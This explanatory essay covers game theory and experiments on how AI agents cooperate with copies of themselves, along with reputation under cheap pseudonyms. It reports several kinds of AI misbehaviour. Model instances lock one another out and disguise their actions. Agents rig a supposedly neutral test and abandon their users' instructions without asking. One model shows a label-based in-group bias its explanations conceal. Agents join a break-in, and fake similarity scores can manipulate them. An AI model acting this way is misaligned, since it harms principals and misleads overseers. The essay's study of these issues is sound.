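*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into an equilibrium concept for symmetric games, in which all players have the same actions and payoffs. Everyone starts with the same strategy, and one player considers switching to another. To test for a Nash equilibrium, the player assumes that everyone else keeps the original strategy. To test for a similarity equilibrium, the player assumes that each of the others makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise does not switch. Under either test, the original strategy is an equilibrium if no switch raises the player's expected payoff.

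Suppose both agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma are cooperating, for a payoff of 2 each, and one considers defecting. With probability b the other also defects and each gets 1. Otherwise the defector gets 3. The expected payoff from defecting is b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b, which is more than 2 when b is below 1/2. If both are instead defecting, for a payoff of 1 each, an agent that switches to cooperating gets 2 if the other also switches, again with probability b, and 0 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 2b, which is more than 1 when b is above 1/2. So mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium when b is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below 1/2.

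This threshold is consistent with the earlier one of 3/4. Suppose Bob's agent follows the same reasoning as Alice's with probability b and otherwise tosses a coin. The coin matches her agent's choice half the time, so the agents match with probability p = b + (1 − b)/2, which is 3/4 when b is 1/2.

Cooperating in this game lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. The threshold for b is the loss divided by the gain, so it is 1/2 here and would fall to 1/5 if the gain rose to 5. Biologists use the same condition, called Hamilton's rule, with genetic relatedness in place of b, to predict when an animal will make sacrifices for a relative.

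When b is 0, no one else switches when one player does, so the similarity equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy. When b is 1, everyone switches together, so players compare only outcomes in which they all act alike, and the best of these is the equilibrium. Players in the economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium make a similar comparison, but they do so because they ask what they would want everyone to do, whether or not they expect others to follow.

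Similarity also helps with the service-quality game, in which two nearly aligned agents choose levels from 0 to 7 and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Kundu and colleagues analyse a pricing game with the same structure. Their result implies that when similarity b is above 2/3, the only equilibrium in the quality game is for both agents to choose 7. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium only when b is at most 2/9, because an agent that switches from 0 to 7 gets 9 if the other agent also switches, compared with 2 for staying at 0. But between 2/9 and 1/2 the game has no similarity equilibrium, so the theory makes no prediction for moderately similar agents.

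In games with several Nash equilibria, similarity between players can remove the worse ones. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between hunting a hare, which is worth 3 and can be caught alone, and hunting a stag, which is worth 5 to each but takes both of them to catch. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so both hunting hares is a Nash equilibrium. But if a hunter who switches to the stag expects the other to switch too with probability b, switching is worth 5b on average. When b is above 3/5, this is more than the 3 from a hare, and hunting the stag together is the only similarity equilibrium.

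With more players, the switch works fully only if everyone joins. Among n players, the others all join with probability bⁿ⁻¹. Kundu and colleagues prove that in any similarity equilibrium, each player's payoff is at most R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) below the best they could all get by acting alike, where R is the gap between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. The table shows this limit as a share of R when b is 0.9. It also shows the b needed for full cooperation in a game where each player can keep 1 unit or put it in a pool that grows by half before the players divide it equally.

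| Players | Largest possible shortfall at b = 0.9 | b needed to fill the pool |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 10% | 0.33 |
| **3** | 19% | 0.50 |
| **5** | 34% | 0.58 |
| **11** | 65% | 0.63 |

The guarantee is nearly useless for a large group, but it covers the worst case across all symmetric games. In the pool game, full cooperation never requires a b above 2/3, however many players there are, because each additional player who joins in still adds to the pool.

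Kundu and colleagues designed the concept mainly to describe how language models respond to information about similarity. They don't claim that ideally rational agents would follow it. A causal reasoner who regards b as only a correlation will defect whatever its value.

### Responding to a measured difference

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows how similarity can lead to cooperation without requiring anyone to reason evidentially. In the paper's model, two principals, Alice and Bob, each submit a policy to act for them. Before acting, each policy receives a number that measures how different the two policies are. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that their policies came from the same code base.

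In the simplest case, each policy cooperates if the reported difference is no greater than its threshold, and otherwise defects. The reported difference is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, added separately for each policy. If Alice and Bob both submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, so the reported difference never exceeds 1 and both policies always cooperate.

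Suppose Bob lowers his threshold to 0.9 so that his policy sometimes defects. The gap is now 0.1, so his policy defects whenever the noise is above 0.8, which is 20 per cent of the time. This gains him 0.2. But Alice's policy also responds to the gap, and defects whenever the noise is above 0.9, which is 10 per cent of the time. Bob loses 2 each time it does, or 0.2 on average, which cancels his gain. He therefore has no reason to lower his threshold, but no strong reason not to. If Alice's cooperation were worth 3 to him instead of 2, he would lose 0.3 and gain only 0.2, so lowering it would leave him worse off.

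Bob's reasoning is entirely causal, because changing his policy changes the number that Alice's policy receives, which changes what her policy does. In the similarity equilibrium, by contrast, an agent's switch is only evidence that others will switch. Causal reasoning like Bob's avoids the philosophical dispute, but the agents need a credible measurement that responds to any change a principal makes. It is also still an equilibrium for both policies to defect even against exact copies.

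With a suitable measure of difference, this kind of game can support the same range of outcomes as programs that read each other's code, including lopsided ones, such as Alice's policy defecting a third of the time while Bob's never does. But these lopsided outcomes require strange measures, which assign a small difference to two policies that behave differently and a large one to two identical policies. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that more natural measures narrow the choice of equilibrium. The measure must treat both players alike, assign the smallest differences to copies, and let a principal act as it likes while appearing as different as possible. With such a measure, in symmetric games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. Similarity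 can therefore make it easier to select an equilibrium, a problem that full transparency leaves open.

### Different roles and instructions

The case for cooperating with a copy is simplest when both agents face the same choice. If one copy is selling a car and the other is buying it, the seller can't easily treat its asking price as evidence of what the buyer will offer. Each agent could instead choose a policy for both roles, as if a coin toss had yet to decide who sells. An agent that expects to be the buyer half the time has no reason to favour sellers. But it has to stick to that policy after learning that it is the seller, when it might want to abandon it.

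Unequal stakes can break the link between the agents' choices even when their actions have the same names. Suppose cooperating costs either agent 1, but Alice's cooperation gives Bob 2 while Bob's gives Alice only 1.25. Both still gain from mutual cooperation. Under the cost-over-benefit rule, Bob's agent should cooperate when b is above 0.5, and Alice's when b is above 0.8. At b = 0.7, the same reasoning leads Bob's agent to cooperate and Alice's to defect. If the agents can see this, they no longer expect to act alike, and Bob's agent loses its reason to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld leave it to future research whether anyone can build learning agents that cooperate with near-copies in complex, asymmetric situations.

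Kundu and colleagues note that two language-model agents are exact copies only if they share the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. Exact copies will therefore be rare among agents that serve different people, since even agents in the same role may have different instructions. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that agents can also resemble each other without a common origin, because separate training can lead to the same solution.

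The case for cooperating with a copy depends on whether the part the two agents share determines their decisions. If Bob has told his agent always to cooperate, that instruction determines its choice, and Alice's agent learns nothing about the choice from its own deliberation. If the prompts differ only in the principals' names, the agents may effectively be exact copies. An agent usually can't see the other's prompt, so it has to guess which case applies.

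### Does the link survive further thought?

An agent that has concluded that both copies will cooperate might then decide to defect for a payoff of 3. Hofstadter answers that the other player will reason the same way and defect too. He compares hoping to outwit a like-minded player to wishing that a friend with exactly your taste in music would go to a concert you are skipping and tell you about it. The more you trust that the friend shares your taste, the surer you can be that the friend will skip it too.

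This answer works for exact copies, because any afterthought that occurs to one also occurs to the other. It is weaker for near-copies. If Alice pays for her agent to think longer, it may reach a step in the reasoning that Bob's agent never reaches.

Some philosophers argue that evidential reasoners should often defect too, a reply known as the tickle defence. Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents tend to act alike because training gave both an inclination to cooperate. If Alice's agent can detect this inclination in itself, its choice gives it no further evidence about Bob's agent, so it can defect without expecting Bob's agent to do the same. The defence fails for exact copies, which share every step of their reasoning, but it could apply to agents that share only a background tendency.

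Similarity can also magnify doubt. Hofstadter describes a game in which twenty people can each push a button to get 100 dollars. If nobody pushes, everyone gets 1,000 dollars, but if even one person does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining has the higher expected payoff as long as each of the others has less than about an 11 per cent chance of pushing. But a player who wavers slightly, and expects the others to be similar, has to conclude that they are wavering too. That makes pushing more attractive, which gives everyone more reason to waver. Hofstadter calls this reverberant doubt and suspects that quick, logical thinkers would be more prone to it than slower ones.

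### Choosing a decision theory for an agent

Designers may not need to know which decision theory is correct. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* asks instead which one a designer would build into a machine, and what would happen if they did. Suppose one company supplies the agents for both Alice and Bob, and neither customer can alter them. The company's design then determines both moves. Even if the company considers only what its design causes, it should build an agent that cooperates with its copies, because each customer then gets a payoff of 2 instead of the 1 they would get if both agents defected.

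If Alice and Bob can alter their agents, they face a prisoner's dilemma themselves. Alice gains by secretly changing her agent to defect while Bob's agent still takes it for a copy, and Bob gains by doing the same. An evidential reasoner might say that Alice's decision to cheat is evidence that Bob will cheat too, but two customers are usually much less alike than two copies of a program. A check that detects the alteration is more dependable, such as CliqueBot's comparison of program texts or the measure of difference used in the model by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues.

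A causal agent might see the advantage of cooperating with its copies and rewrite itself to do so, but a commenter on the essay *Can you control the past* points out that the rewritten agent would still ignore correlations that existed before the change. The agent has a causal reason to make itself cooperate with copies made after the rewrite, because the rewrite affects them. It has no such reason to cooperate with copies that already exist, even if they are rewriting themselves in the same way at the same moment. A developer who wants all copies of an agent to cooperate with one another would therefore have to build that in before releasing the first one.

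## How do language models behave when they meet copies of themselves?

Philosophers still disagree about whether an agent should cooperate with its copy, but language models already face this choice. Kundu and colleagues tested nine models on a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0. In the prompt, the researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They also told it how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage, and that the other agent could see this score too. They varied the score from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten and ran each case ten times.

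### Cooperation and stated similarity

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected almost every time. The exception was OpenAI's older GPT-4o, which sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected under every prompt.

Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 always defected at a score of 0 and always cooperated at 100 per cent. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent, but never at 100 per cent.

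The models' written reasoning suggests why Claude reversed itself. At 80 per cent, Claude sometimes treated the score as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice, which gives cooperating an expected payoff of 1.6 and defecting 1.4. At 100 per cent, it argued that both agents would recognise defection as dominant and therefore defect. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same argument. Hofstadter also starts from the premise that both agents reason alike, but concludes that they should cooperate.

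The range of 60 to 80 per cent fits the theory fairly well. If the score is the probability that the two choices match, cooperating has the higher expected payoff above 75 per cent, so a model tested in steps of ten percentage points should start cooperating at 80. Most often, though, the models assumed that an agent that didn't follow their reasoning would defect. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff above 50 per cent, as in the similarity equilibrium, and a model should start cooperating at 60. When the researchers let Gemini reason for longer, it switched sharply to cooperating at 50 per cent.

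Changing the payoffs also had roughly the predicted effect. Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit that a cooperator gives the other agent from 2 to 5 and then to 10, which lowers the similarity equilibrium's threshold to 20 per cent and then to 10 per cent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time once similarity scores reached 10 to 30 per cent. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made no real difference, as predicted.

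These models seem to cooperate to increase their own payoffs. Kundu and colleagues had another language model classify the reasoning, and it found concern for the agent's own payoff throughout. Superrational arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of cases. Concern for the players' combined payoff stayed rare.

Other results are harder to explain as careful calculation. Describing two agents as 20 per cent different should have the same effect as describing them as 80 per cent similar. But when the prompt gave the percentage difference instead, Claude stopped cooperating altogether, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0 per cent.

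Some models also departed from the similarity equilibrium in games with a third player. In the shared-pool game, all three players should contribute at that equilibrium when the score is above 50 per cent. Gemini contributed at high rates once the score reached 60 per cent, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude never contributed.

### Scores based on random noise

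A similarity score is useful only if it reflects how the other agent will act in the game. Kundu and colleagues therefore told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. The sources included moral dilemmas, personality tests, difficult exam questions and Newcomb-like problems. As a control, they told the models in some prompts that the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls.

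The source of the score made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when the score came from random noise. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised that such a score meant nothing, but when it was 100 per cent, one of them still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and the other 67 per cent. People can make a similar mistake. Some experiments have found that they are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

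An agent that trusts any high score is easy to exploit. If Bob can get a false score of 95 per cent into the prompt of Alice's agent, his own agent can defect and collect 3. He may not even need a number, because Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

The researchers also computed real similarity scores for pairs of models and had the models play each other. One method measured how often the two models' answers agreed, with some adjustments for the type of question. In the other, each model read its opponent's answers and reasoning, then estimated how similar the two models were without seeing its own answers. The table shows the average payoff under each method. Mutual defection would give 1 and mutual cooperation 2.

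| Source of the score | Agreement between answers | Models' own estimates |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral dilemmas** | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| **Personality test** | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| **Newcomb-like problems** | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| **Difficult exam questions** | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models often gave different answers to the exam questions, so their agreement scores were low and they almost always defected. When they read each other's reasoning on the same questions, they rated themselves as similar and mostly cooperated. It isn't clear which score is the right one, because two models can disagree about chemistry and still play the Prisoner's Dilemma the same way. GPT-5.4 mini defects whatever the score, so a high score of either kind is a poor reason to expect it to cooperate.

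### Shared reasoning or shared identity?

An agent might cooperate with its copy because it expects the copy to choose as it does, or because it favours its own kind. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) separated these explanations in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. When a stranger's choices were correlated with a model's own in the same way as a copy's, the model cooperated with both equally. In these games, identity mattered only as evidence of how the other agent would choose.

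Agents can also find such clues themselves. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) gave agents a record of earlier play from which to infer whether another agent was similar. Agents that planned ahead consistently settled into cooperation in simple social dilemmas. The researchers attribute this to an agent's uncertainty about its own decision-making. An agent doesn't know what it will do until it has finished deliberating, so its decision to cooperate gives it new evidence about what a similar partner will do. The record of play gave agents much more information than a single percentage would, and it may be harder to fake.

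This is evidential reasoning, and more capable models may be more inclined to it. In 2025, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of decision theory questions about Newcomb-like problems and found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same correlation in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7.

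If the trend continues, future models could become more willing to cooperate with their copies without any developer intending it. But a model may not act on its answers to questions about decision theory. In the experiment with similarity scores, one developer's small model defected against a perfectly similar agent, while a small model from another developer cooperated, so training evidently matters as well as capability.

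### When copies need to differ

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, copies do well if they both cooperate. In other situations they do better by making different choices. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two firms whose AI agents screen the same job applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can focus on the applicants' CVs or their letters, which are equally informative. If the agents choose different documents, 73 per cent of each firm's recruits are highly productive. If they choose the same one, the firms make the same mistakes and the figure falls to 69 per cent.

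To test how well language models handle both kinds of situation, the researchers put 12 open questions to 301 people and 16 models, asking them to name, for example, a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others would earn a reward if their answer matched a partner's, and the rest if it differed. The table shows the percentage of answer pairs that matched.

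| | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| **Two copies of one model** | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| **Two different models** | 36 | 52 | 8 |

Ballestero and colleagues use "primary monoculture" for similarity that exists without any reward, and "strategic monoculture" for cases where agents adjust how similar they are in response to incentives. For example, few models chose 1 when any positive number would do, but 79 per cent of answers were 1 when the models had to match.

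The copies' success at matching comes mostly from primary monoculture, their tendency to give the same answer even when they have no reason to match. A reward for matching raised agreement by 14 percentage points among copies and 17 among people, but the copies started from a much higher level. Trying to match lowered agreement for some models. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 89 per cent of the time when they had no reason to match, and 79 per cent when they were trying to.

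Copies are at a disadvantage when they are rewarded for choosing differently. Suppose two copies with the same information each choose one of n options. Since they use the same probabilities, they match at least 1/n of the time, and only equal probabilities for every option achieve this minimum. If they are choosing a letter of the alphabet, the minimum is about 4 per cent. If they don't randomise at all, they match every time. People can differ without randomising because their tastes and experiences differ.

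*Playing games with Large language models* (2025) reports that language models' choices are often heavily biased even when the prompt asks for randomness. This bias explains only part of why copies choose the same answer when they are trying to differ. Ballestero and colleagues found that two copies matched 27 per cent of the time when trying to differ, but only 12 per cent when each was asked to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random.

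So the models could have done better with methods they already had. Their reasoning shows that they usually looked for an obscure answer instead, and a copy looking for an obscure answer is likely to find the same one. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's output more random, helped them differ but made them worse at matching. Even at the highest setting, the models were worse at differing than people were.

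Telling the models that they faced an exact copy had little effect on their choices. They wrote more about randomising, but matched only 2 percentage points less often when they needed to differ. One model, Gemma 3 27B, did not seem to respond to the incentives at all. Its copies matched 92 per cent of the time when rewarded for matching and 93 per cent when rewarded for differing.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in games with payoff tables. The researchers told each of 13 models that the other player was running the same model, and had them play single rounds without communicating. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 meaning that the copies did as well as in the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium.

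In the Prisoner's Dilemma, most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, so knowing that they faced a copy produced some cooperation. In games where players had to choose different actions, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. The two larger models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in these games too. The copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, which may have given the larger models a way to take different roles. A designer can create such a difference deliberately, for instance by numbering the copies.

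In games between teams, with four to six agents in all, the smaller models did much worse. When each agent had three actions, nearly all the models scored below the Nash equilibrium in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that an agent with one partner only has to predict one other choice, whereas an agent in a team has to predict how several teammates will divide among the actions. They didn't test the two larger models in teams because of the cost.

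### Larger groups that act alike

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes larger groups of Claude agents working on open-ended tasks. In one experiment, 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to make something impressive, more than half the agents chose one of the same two projects. Agents with similar projects ran into the same problems even though they could all talk to one another.

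Language model agents can do worse when they all adopt the same strategy. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their payoffs.

The agents also had to share a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. Without another way to coordinate, each agent checked the queue about 30 times a second to try to get its own jobs accepted. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. This strategy might have given a single agent an advantage, but it was useless when every agent used it.

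Anthropic suggests giving agents a shared forum where they can agree on rules, though whether this works depends on their instructions and how cooperative the model is. It also expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. It still expects them to act much more alike than people would in the same situation.

### One model, three incompatible tasks

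All the agents in those groups had the same task. Copies that work for different principals will often have different tasks, and Anthropic tested what happens when those tasks conflict. Each of three instances of the same model was told to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed, and only one could succeed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, for up to four hours at a time, after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

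Instances of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's work, locked one another out of the system and disguised what they were doing. Because they had the same weights, each could presumably have worked out that the others were following instructions too, but many didn't consider this until the conflict had escalated.

Anthropic classified each run by how it ended. A truce meant that all three agents agreed on a solution, such as standing down and asking a person to decide. Some runs ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Others ended because all but one agent gave up, and in the rest the agents never settled the conflict.

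- Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs.
- Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens with each model were still unresolved after four hours.
- Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview usually settled within two hours.

Mythos 5 had a high rate of truces, but it didn't always avoid conflict. In some runs with Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, one agent won by locking the others out, then restored their access and negotiated. Anthropic warns that a more capable model can take forceful action faster without being any better at cooperating.

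Several groups of Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which language performed best and to let the winner take over. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and it won. The losing agents accepted the result, which ended the conflict, but they abandoned their users' instructions without asking. The users might well object to that, even if it was better than an endless fight.

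The three instances had the same weights but different goals, because their goals came largely from their instructions. An agent that knows it is dealing with a copy can infer something about how the copy reasons, but it still has to find out the copy's goals.

Copies don't automatically share information either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents running on the same model had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups based on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups based on the other models only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. Their members either failed to mention what only they knew or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

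### Concern for other models

When the agents discussed so far cooperated, they did so mainly because they expected to benefit. An agent could also cooperate because it cares what happens to the other agent. If an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma values each point for the other agent at more than half a point of its own, cooperating is better for it whatever the other agent does, so it doesn't need a theory about copies to cooperate.

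In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) looked for welfare regard, a tendency to care, for another's own sake, whether one's actions help or hurt it. They studied five models: Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Whether language models have welfare is an open question, but a model might act as if other models did.

The researchers built seven realistic work settings. In one, a model managed an agent that was receiving abusive comments on its code. The model could comfort the agent or report the reviewer. In another, the model's jobs filled a shared computing queue, and it could give up places to an agent that was unable to start. In a third, the researchers asked the model to design experiments that might distress the model it was testing, and checked whether the designer raised concerns or added safeguards.

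Averaged across the settings, Claude showed apparent regard for welfare 38 per cent of the time, and the other models did so 27 to 32 per cent of the time. The models' ranking varied widely between settings. For example, Grok almost never comforted anyone but gave up its place in the queue most often.

Claude and Gemini treated members of their own model family better than others, while Grok treated other Groks worse. On average, a model's treatment of its own family and of other families differed by as much as 13 percentage points. Claude's preference appeared in five of seven settings, though in one of those five it disappeared in a repeat test.

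Cassel and colleagues then changed the labels. In a task about obtaining resources, Claude shared with GPT-5.5 in 51 per cent of cases when it was labelled Opus 4.8, but shared with a real Opus 4.8 in only 15 per cent of cases when it was labelled GPT-5.5. Only the label had a significant effect, although the two models behaved differently. Claude rarely mentioned the label when explaining its decisions. When it shared, it usually said that sharing was efficient, and when it didn't, it usually said that it needed to focus on its own task.

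This seems to conflict with the finding by Za and colleagues that a correlated stranger does as well as a correlated copy. Both results could hold if a model treats the family name as a sign that the other agent will reason as it does, which Cassel and colleagues mention as a possible justification for greater trust. But that would not explain why Grok treats other Groks worse. Za and colleagues also controlled what the model believed about the other agent's choices, while in the work settings the model had to draw its own conclusions from a name.

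A preference based on a label is easy to exploit, since any agent can call itself Claude. It can also be unfair to principals. Cassel and colleagues imagine a lender whose agent offers better terms to customers represented by agents of its own family. The lender might never notice, because the agent's explanations wouldn't reveal the preference. And when an agent gives up its place in a queue, its principal waits longer.

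The study does not show that concern for welfare caused any of this behaviour. The models may have been imitating human manners, avoiding anything that looks like harm, or extending their general habit of being helpful. The same doubt applies to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, where the evaluator METR found that agents joined the attack partly from "a general inclination to help their peers". Cassel and colleagues point out that agents could have made the same sacrifices without caring about any other individual if they regarded the whole group as one larger self.

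### From laboratory games to real use

A model's behavior in one game can be a poor predictor of its behavior in another. *More at Stake* (2026) studied five models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that cooperation depended on the language of the prompt and the size of the payoffs. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five cooperated more if the prompt gave them a selfish personality than if it gave them a cooperative one. At larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more with the cooperative personality. Kundu and colleagues found no such effect when they multiplied their payoffs, but they used single-round games and never tested payoffs below the standard values.

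Results also go out of date. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as more cooperative and forgiving than people in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Newer models defect by default in single-round games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models across 38 games and finds that cooperation differs between providers and between generations, while competitive play has become more similar. A principal's agent could therefore treat others quite differently after an upgrade to a new version of the same model.

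Deployed agents also have long instructions, tools and a history of earlier work, and they rarely see a payoff table or a similarity score. Cassel and colleagues used work settings that are closer to these conditions, but a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Such a suspicion appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of transcripts, though the models may have had it more often without expressing it.

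Za and colleagues developed a method that partly predicts a model's choices in new scenarios after observing it in 5 to 10 others. On average, it explained about half of the variation in behaviour, and 70 per cent in the most predictable cases. The forecasts were for games of the same general kind as those observed, so anyone deploying many copies of an agent would learn more by running them together on the actual job, with the different instructions their principals are likely to give them.

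## What happens to reputation when agents can be copied, reset and renamed?

A record of an agent's past behaviour is of little use unless others can recognise the agent when it returns, and the same is true of the threat of retaliation in repeated play.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) uses the term "identity friction" for the difficulty people have in becoming someone else, which software has very little of. Bob can open a new account for his agent or start a fresh copy. He can wipe its memory, which erases anything it learned from being punished. He can also keep the agent's name but replace the underlying model, so that its good ratings describe its predecessor. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that standard reputation methods assume stable identities and do not directly address such replacements.

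### The price of a free name

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied how cooperation changes when people can take new names for free, with internet forums and auction sites in mind. In their model, players meet at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round, some leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done, but not who is behind it.

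If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate with newcomers and players in good standing, and defect against anyone who broke this rule in the previous round. An offender gains 1, then loses 2 in the next round, when it has to cooperate with a partner who defects. This deters defection as long as the offender has at least a 50% chance of still being in the game for that round. It fails if players can change names freely, because an offender can return as a newcomer and avoid the loss.

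The players could instead all defect forever once anyone defects, since a new name wouldn't help the defector then. But a single slip would end cooperation for everybody, and in a large market somebody slips in almost every round. A sturdier convention is for newcomers to cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect in return. When turnover is low, established players need to defect about half the time. The newcomer loses 2 each time they do, or 1 on average, which cancels the gain from defecting and coming back under a new name.

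The established player gains only half of what the newcomer loses, so the group loses about half a point for each player who joins. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better. Honest newcomers have to bear this loss because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. Players who stay for ten rounds on average lose about 5 per cent of the gains from cooperation, and those who stay for four lose about 14 per cent. Agents created for one task and then deleted do badly under this system because they are always newcomers.

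### Entry fees and bonds

A fee for each new name can replace the dues. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the market after each round, and everyone cooperates with newcomers who have paid a fee F. Bob's agent gains 1 by defecting, but then needs a new name unless it leaves, so defecting costs 0.9F on average. Any fee above 1.11 therefore makes cooperating the better choice. An agent that always cooperates pays the fee once and earns 1 more per round than it would under mutual defection, or 10 more over an average stay.

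Bob could also post a bond, which he gets back unless his agent cheats. A bond costs honest principals less than a fee and deters even an agent that knows it is about to leave. But it requires a judge to decide who cheated. If the judge catches 80 per cent of defections, the bond must be above 1/0.8 = 1.25. Friedman and Resnick see the main advantage of fees as that they need no judge.

Fees work badly when some players are much richer than others. Friedman and Resnick consider wealthy players who value each unit of money only a hundredth as much as ordinary players do. Deterring them takes a fee of about 111, but an ordinary player gains only 10 from taking part, so would stay away.

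An agent's temptation to cheat can also grow with its reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows this in a model where a better record attracts more business, which gives the agent more to steal. Suppose an agent earns 2 per cent of the money it handles, could steal half of it, and would need $1,000 to start again. Counting only immediate gains, stealing earns more than honest work once the agent handles more than about $2,080. At $100,000, it would net $49,000 from stealing and $2,000 from honest work.

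The prospect of future fees may still keep the agent honest, but this incentive is weaker if it can rebuild a good record quickly. A deposit that grows with the sums the agent handles is more reliable. In this example, a deposit of 48 per cent of those sums removes the immediate gain from stealing at any volume. But locking up that much money is expensive, which makes honest work less profitable too.

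### One principal, many names

A principal can also use many names at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. In a majority vote, whoever enters the most agents wins. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, review the search for false-name-proof rules, under which nobody gains by using more than one name. For a vote between two options, the best such rule picks an option if everyone agrees on it and otherwise tosses a coin, so a single dissenter can reduce the choice of 100 other voters to chance.

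Bidders can also use false names to gain an advantage in auctions. Suppose two items are for sale. Alice values the pair at $80 and Bob values it at $100, and neither has any use for one item alone. In a standard design, the items go to the combination of bids with the highest total, and each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. If both bid honestly, Bob wins. But Alice can send two agents that each bid $80 for a different item. Together they outbid Bob. Either agent could have bid as little as $20 and still won, so each pays $20 and Alice gets the pair for $40.

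The auctioneer could prevent this by selling the items only as a pair, to the highest bidder at the second-highest price. But the two $80 bids might have come from two real buyers, Carol and Dave, who each wanted one item. The pair would then go to Bob, who values it at $100, even though Carol and Dave together value the items at $160. The auctioneer sees the same bids in both cases. According to Conitzer and Yokoo, no false-name-proof auction for combinations of items can always give the items to the people who value them most.

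Better voting rules are possible if extra names cost something. For instance, two tied options could each have a 50% chance of winning, with each vote of lead adding one percentage point to the leader's chance until it is certain to win at a lead of 50. An extra vote is then worth at most a hundredth of the value of winning, so nobody has reason to buy a name that costs more than that. Leads above 50 are common in a large electorate, so the rule usually gives the same result there as a majority vote.

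The organisers could also check only some of the voters. If one option leads by 60 votes to 40, they ask 41 of its supporters to prove who they are, discard any who don't respond, and recount if necessary. For AI agents, the organisers have to check who the principals are, because 41 separate programs may all belong to Alice.

### When one copy's betrayal counts against all

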